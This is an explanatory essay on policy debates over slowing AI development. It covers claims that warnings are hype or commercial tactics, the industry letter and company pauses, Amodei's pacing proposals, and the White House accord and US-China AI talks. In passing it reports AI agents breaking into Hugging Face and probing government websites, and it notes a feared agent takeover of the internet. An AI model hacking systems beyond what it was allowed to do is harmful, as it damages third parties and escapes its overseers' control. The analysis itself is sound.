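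### How far the comparison with Bosnia and Rwanda goes

Chan and colleagues do not compare their warning with warnings of mass killing, and neither does Marcus. The comparison is an argument by analogy. It can suggest questions about the word "hype", but events in Rwanda are not evidence about the pace of AI progress.

"Hype" describes forecasts that extend one curve for years much more accurately than it describes reports of what AI systems can already do. The people who use the word also have less inside information than officials had in the 1990s. In April 1994, UN headquarters had cables from Kigali that newspaper readers had not seen, and it still concentrated on a ceasefire. With AI, some of the people giving the warnings work for the companies that hold the best data, while sceptics mostly rely on what those companies publish. A sceptic who turns out to be wrong is therefore less likely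 than those officials to have ignored evidence that the public had not seen.

The leading sceptics show little sign of making excuses. *The latest AI scaling graph*, published in Marcus's newsletter, had already objected to METR's chart, questioning whether a measure of how long songwriting takes should average Bob Dylan's afternoon with Leonard Cohen's five years. Narayanan and Kapoor published testable predictions, including one that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. A politician who repeats their arguments might have other motives, and comparing his public and private statements, as historians have done for Bosnia, would be the way to find out. It is too early to tell whether calling the warnings hype has changed any government's policy, since governments also consider their rivals and economic growth.

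The main difference is that in Bosnia and Rwanda the killing was under way and people could observe it. Residents of Kigali saw soldiers searching houses for Tutsi, and survivors from Prijedor could describe who had expelled them. The warning about AI concerns a future rate of progress, which nobody can observe yet and which may never come about. It is reasonable to discount the warning somewhat for that uncertainty, but unreasonable to discount a well-supported report of a massacre because it sounds like an old feud.

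Rwanda before 6 April 1994 is a closer parallel, because the army's militias and lists of opponents could have pointed to either genocide or renewed war. The evidence about AI is also consistent with two outcomes, an intelligence explosion within a few years or progress at about the present rate. An official who could not tell in March 1994 what the lists were for had good reason to find out who was on them, even without proof that a genocide was coming.

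## Warnings of AI acceleration described as commercial competition

A government can believe that AI is speeding up and still set the warnings aside by describing them as commercial competition. It may say that the company giving the warning wants an advantage over its rivals, so nobody should take it at its word. Or it may accept that the danger could be real but say that nobody can slow down because competitors would carry on.

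The claim that AI companies warn of acceleration for commercial advantage resembles the claim that all sides in Bosnia were morally equivalent. A minister who thinks every AI company is out for itself has little reason to believe one more than another, just as a minister who thought every side in Bosnia was guilty had little reason to help one of them. But the companies are much more alike than the parties in Bosnia were. Serb forces expelled people as a matter of policy and the Bosnian government did not, whereas Anthropic, which has given some of the loudest warnings, builds the same kind of systems as its competitors. Moral equivalence also concerns blame for past crimes, while the dispute over AI is about whether to believe a forecast.

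The claim that nobody can stop the AI race resembles the belief that outsiders could do nothing about ancient hatreds, except that the people making the claim are often taking part in the race. John Major's government was not besieging Sarajevo, so it could not end the siege by changing its own conduct. A president or chief executive who says the AI race can't be stopped, and acts on that belief, helps to make it true.

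### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to suit one of its companies. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to a new essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, that criticised people for playing down the disruption AI might cause. Albergotti (2025) summed up the charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* as the claim that talk of AI safety is "a mere commercial tactic".

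Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge and claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

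There is little good evidence that Anthropic has favoured rules that weigh most heavily on small companies, as it should have if Sacks was right. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely spares start-ups. In 2026 Anthropic also argued that governments should have the power to intervene when a company deploys an AI system that poses significant risks. That power would also apply to Anthropic's own products.

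Some of Anthropic's other proposals would hurt competitors. Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop companies from training their models on the output of a rival's model without permission, a practice called distillation. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei replied that the company had never called for a ban on such models but worried about authoritarian governments and cyberattacks. There are safety arguments for his position, since a dangerous model can't be withdrawn once thousands of people have copied it. But measures against cheaper or copied models would also protect Anthropic's sales, so its support for them doesn't show which motive matters more.

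### Money on both sides

Anthropic had much to gain from attention in 2026. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for selling shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was also winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Quartz observed that the long warning about AI Amodei had published that January also read as "a positioning statement".

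The planned share sale could explain some of Amodei's statements better than others. Investors may like to hear how powerful a product is, but they are less likely to welcome a promise to improve it more slowly or a law that limits how fast the company may improve it.

People who dismiss the warnings also have money at stake, so if a financial interest were enough to discredit a speaker, it would discredit them too. Venture capitalists such as Sacks make their living by investing in start-ups, which he said the rules were damaging. Mark Zuckerberg, who has been less supportive of a slowdown than most of his rivals, runs Meta, which is spending heavily to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

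Karpf draws a more useful conclusion from Anthropic's interests. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse, and he is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He thinks distrusting the person who gives the warning is a reason for more public control, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks wanted.

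### Speakers with less to gain

A better check is whether people with less to gain give the same warning. The 22 researchers who warned of an intelligence explosion in September 2026 included academics, who may want attention or grants but do not sell AI.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that same month and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before he fully owned his equity in the company. Giving up that much money is good evidence that he was sincere, but weak evidence that he was right. Some people still suspected an orchestrated campaign. Alberto mentions this possibility in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* but sets it aside as irrelevant.

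The largest group still worked for the companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison counted 1,324 on 2 August. Sacks's explanation fits this letter poorly, because a scheme to help Anthropic against its rivals would be unlikely to attract so many of the rivals' own staff.

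However, the signatories had their own interests at stake. Many employees of these companies own shares in them, and Amodei himself signed. The request also required fairly little of the signatories. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. No signatory promised to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but the statement referred to a need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter is therefore strong evidence that people at competing companies thought a slowdown might be needed, but much weaker evidence that they would accept one that required them to give something up.

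### Why a company might not stop alone

There is a respectable argument for the claim that nobody can risk slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory, in which two parties would both do better if they cooperated, but each has an incentive not to. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to race or to hold back. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A.

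| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

A law can change this, but only if somebody can tell who is racing. If a company that races has to pay a fine worth 2, A gets only 2 by racing if B holds back, and loses 1 if B races too, so holding back is now better in both cases.

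The danger of AI can also change the answer. If racing adds to the risk of a disaster, and this extra risk harms A itself by more than 1, then A should hold back even if B doesn't. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma only if each thinks its own share of the danger is fairly small, so anyone who says that competition makes slowing down impossible has already judged how serious the warning is. A company may also count only the harm to itself and ignore the much larger harm to everyone else, which is a familiar reason for governments to step in.

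Anthropic built this reasoning into its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, until the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

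One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops while level with a careless one may only ensure that the careless one takes the lead. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would stop in a close race, however dangerous their models became. The change is also the clearest example of a decision affected by describing AI acceleration as commercial competition, since it made the position of Anthropic's rivals part of the test for pausing. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge once it became expensive.

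### Companies that stopped anyway

Several companies stopped some of their work in 2026 without an agreement that their rivals would do the same. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August the company announced that it had suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

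Anthropic had similar troubles. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August, said the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

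These pauses were mostly partial or short, and they followed failures in the companies' own systems. A company might not be able to pause for a year even if it can pause for two weeks. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release while Anthropic was competing hard for its customers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivalry makes any restraint impossible. Pausing may also have been in OpenAI's interest, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits or new laws.

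### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei proposed making such restraint general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

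He suggested three steps. First, each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some such agreements could be illegal. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the evaluators matter because they would let each company check that the others were holding back.

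Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would protect the public from misuse, but companies could still use it to accelerate their own research.

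Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month. In effect, he was saying that each company can be trusted to stop when it should. Meta's delay is some evidence for that, but Anthropic had removed a commitment to do so from its policy seven months earlier, citing its competitors.

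The pattern of replies fits commercial interest fairly well. A leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down and keeps their places, and Alberto thought Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that the others would struggle to catch up. The leaders of both companies wanted pacing, while Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, did not see the need. But a sincere company in the lead would have made the same proposal. If Anthropic fell behind, its response would help distinguish the two explanations, because a company that only wanted to protect its lead would then lose interest in pacing.

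Amodei accepts part of the claim that the race can't be stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. But he also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a slower pace, with speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators.

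Amodei also admitted that his company's strategy has conflicting effects. Anthropic can raise the industry's safety standards most easily when it is ahead, because candidates and customers then expect its practices elsewhere, but being ahead also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was drawing others into two races at once, one for safety and one for superintelligence. He considers that a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's own safety standards are too low. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes, though Amodei says the example is less powerful from there. Neither has a measurement of how much less, so it is hard to say whether staying ahead is worth speeding up the field.

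### Trump and the brakes

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

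Three days later Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it also does not create a common auditor or a standard set of tests. None of the accord's four measures limits how fast a company may improve its models.

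On 4 October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which was to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, a deadline that falls in early 2027. Speaking in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the technology had some bad elements and needed care, but that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* quotes the speech in Ukrainian).

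The race with China probably did not cause Trump's refusal. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025, long before anyone asked him to slow the technology down. Lawrence Eagleburger similarly wanted to leave Yugoslavia's future to the Yugoslavs before the war in Bosnia gave him a further reason. Talk of the race also did not rule out all oversight. In June 2026, apparently worried about hacking, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

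The description may have had more influence on what the accord left out. Companies could adopt all four layers without falling far behind anyone, whereas a limit on pace would have meant giving up some of the lead that Trump had said he wanted to keep. But an administration that disliked regulation would have written much the same accord even with no foreign rival. Drafts might settle the question if they showed that someone had proposed a limit on pace and someone else had removed it because of China.

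### Talking to the competitor

Chinese commentators also read Amodei's essay as a competitive move. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, calling his proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced AI. The paper had an obvious interest in saying so, but Amodei had given it some grounds. He wrote that pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he wanted to keep China short of chips throughout. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow down on those terms.

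Even so, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, gives both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one keeps the term "AI". On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should have no illusions about their differences.

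At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the United States and China to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described is broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

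None of these measures slows anyone down. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship could bear, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, sees a more practical obstacle. He says each government needs a domestic system that requires its own companies to report serious incidents before it can tell the other about one. The White House accord does not create such a requirement.
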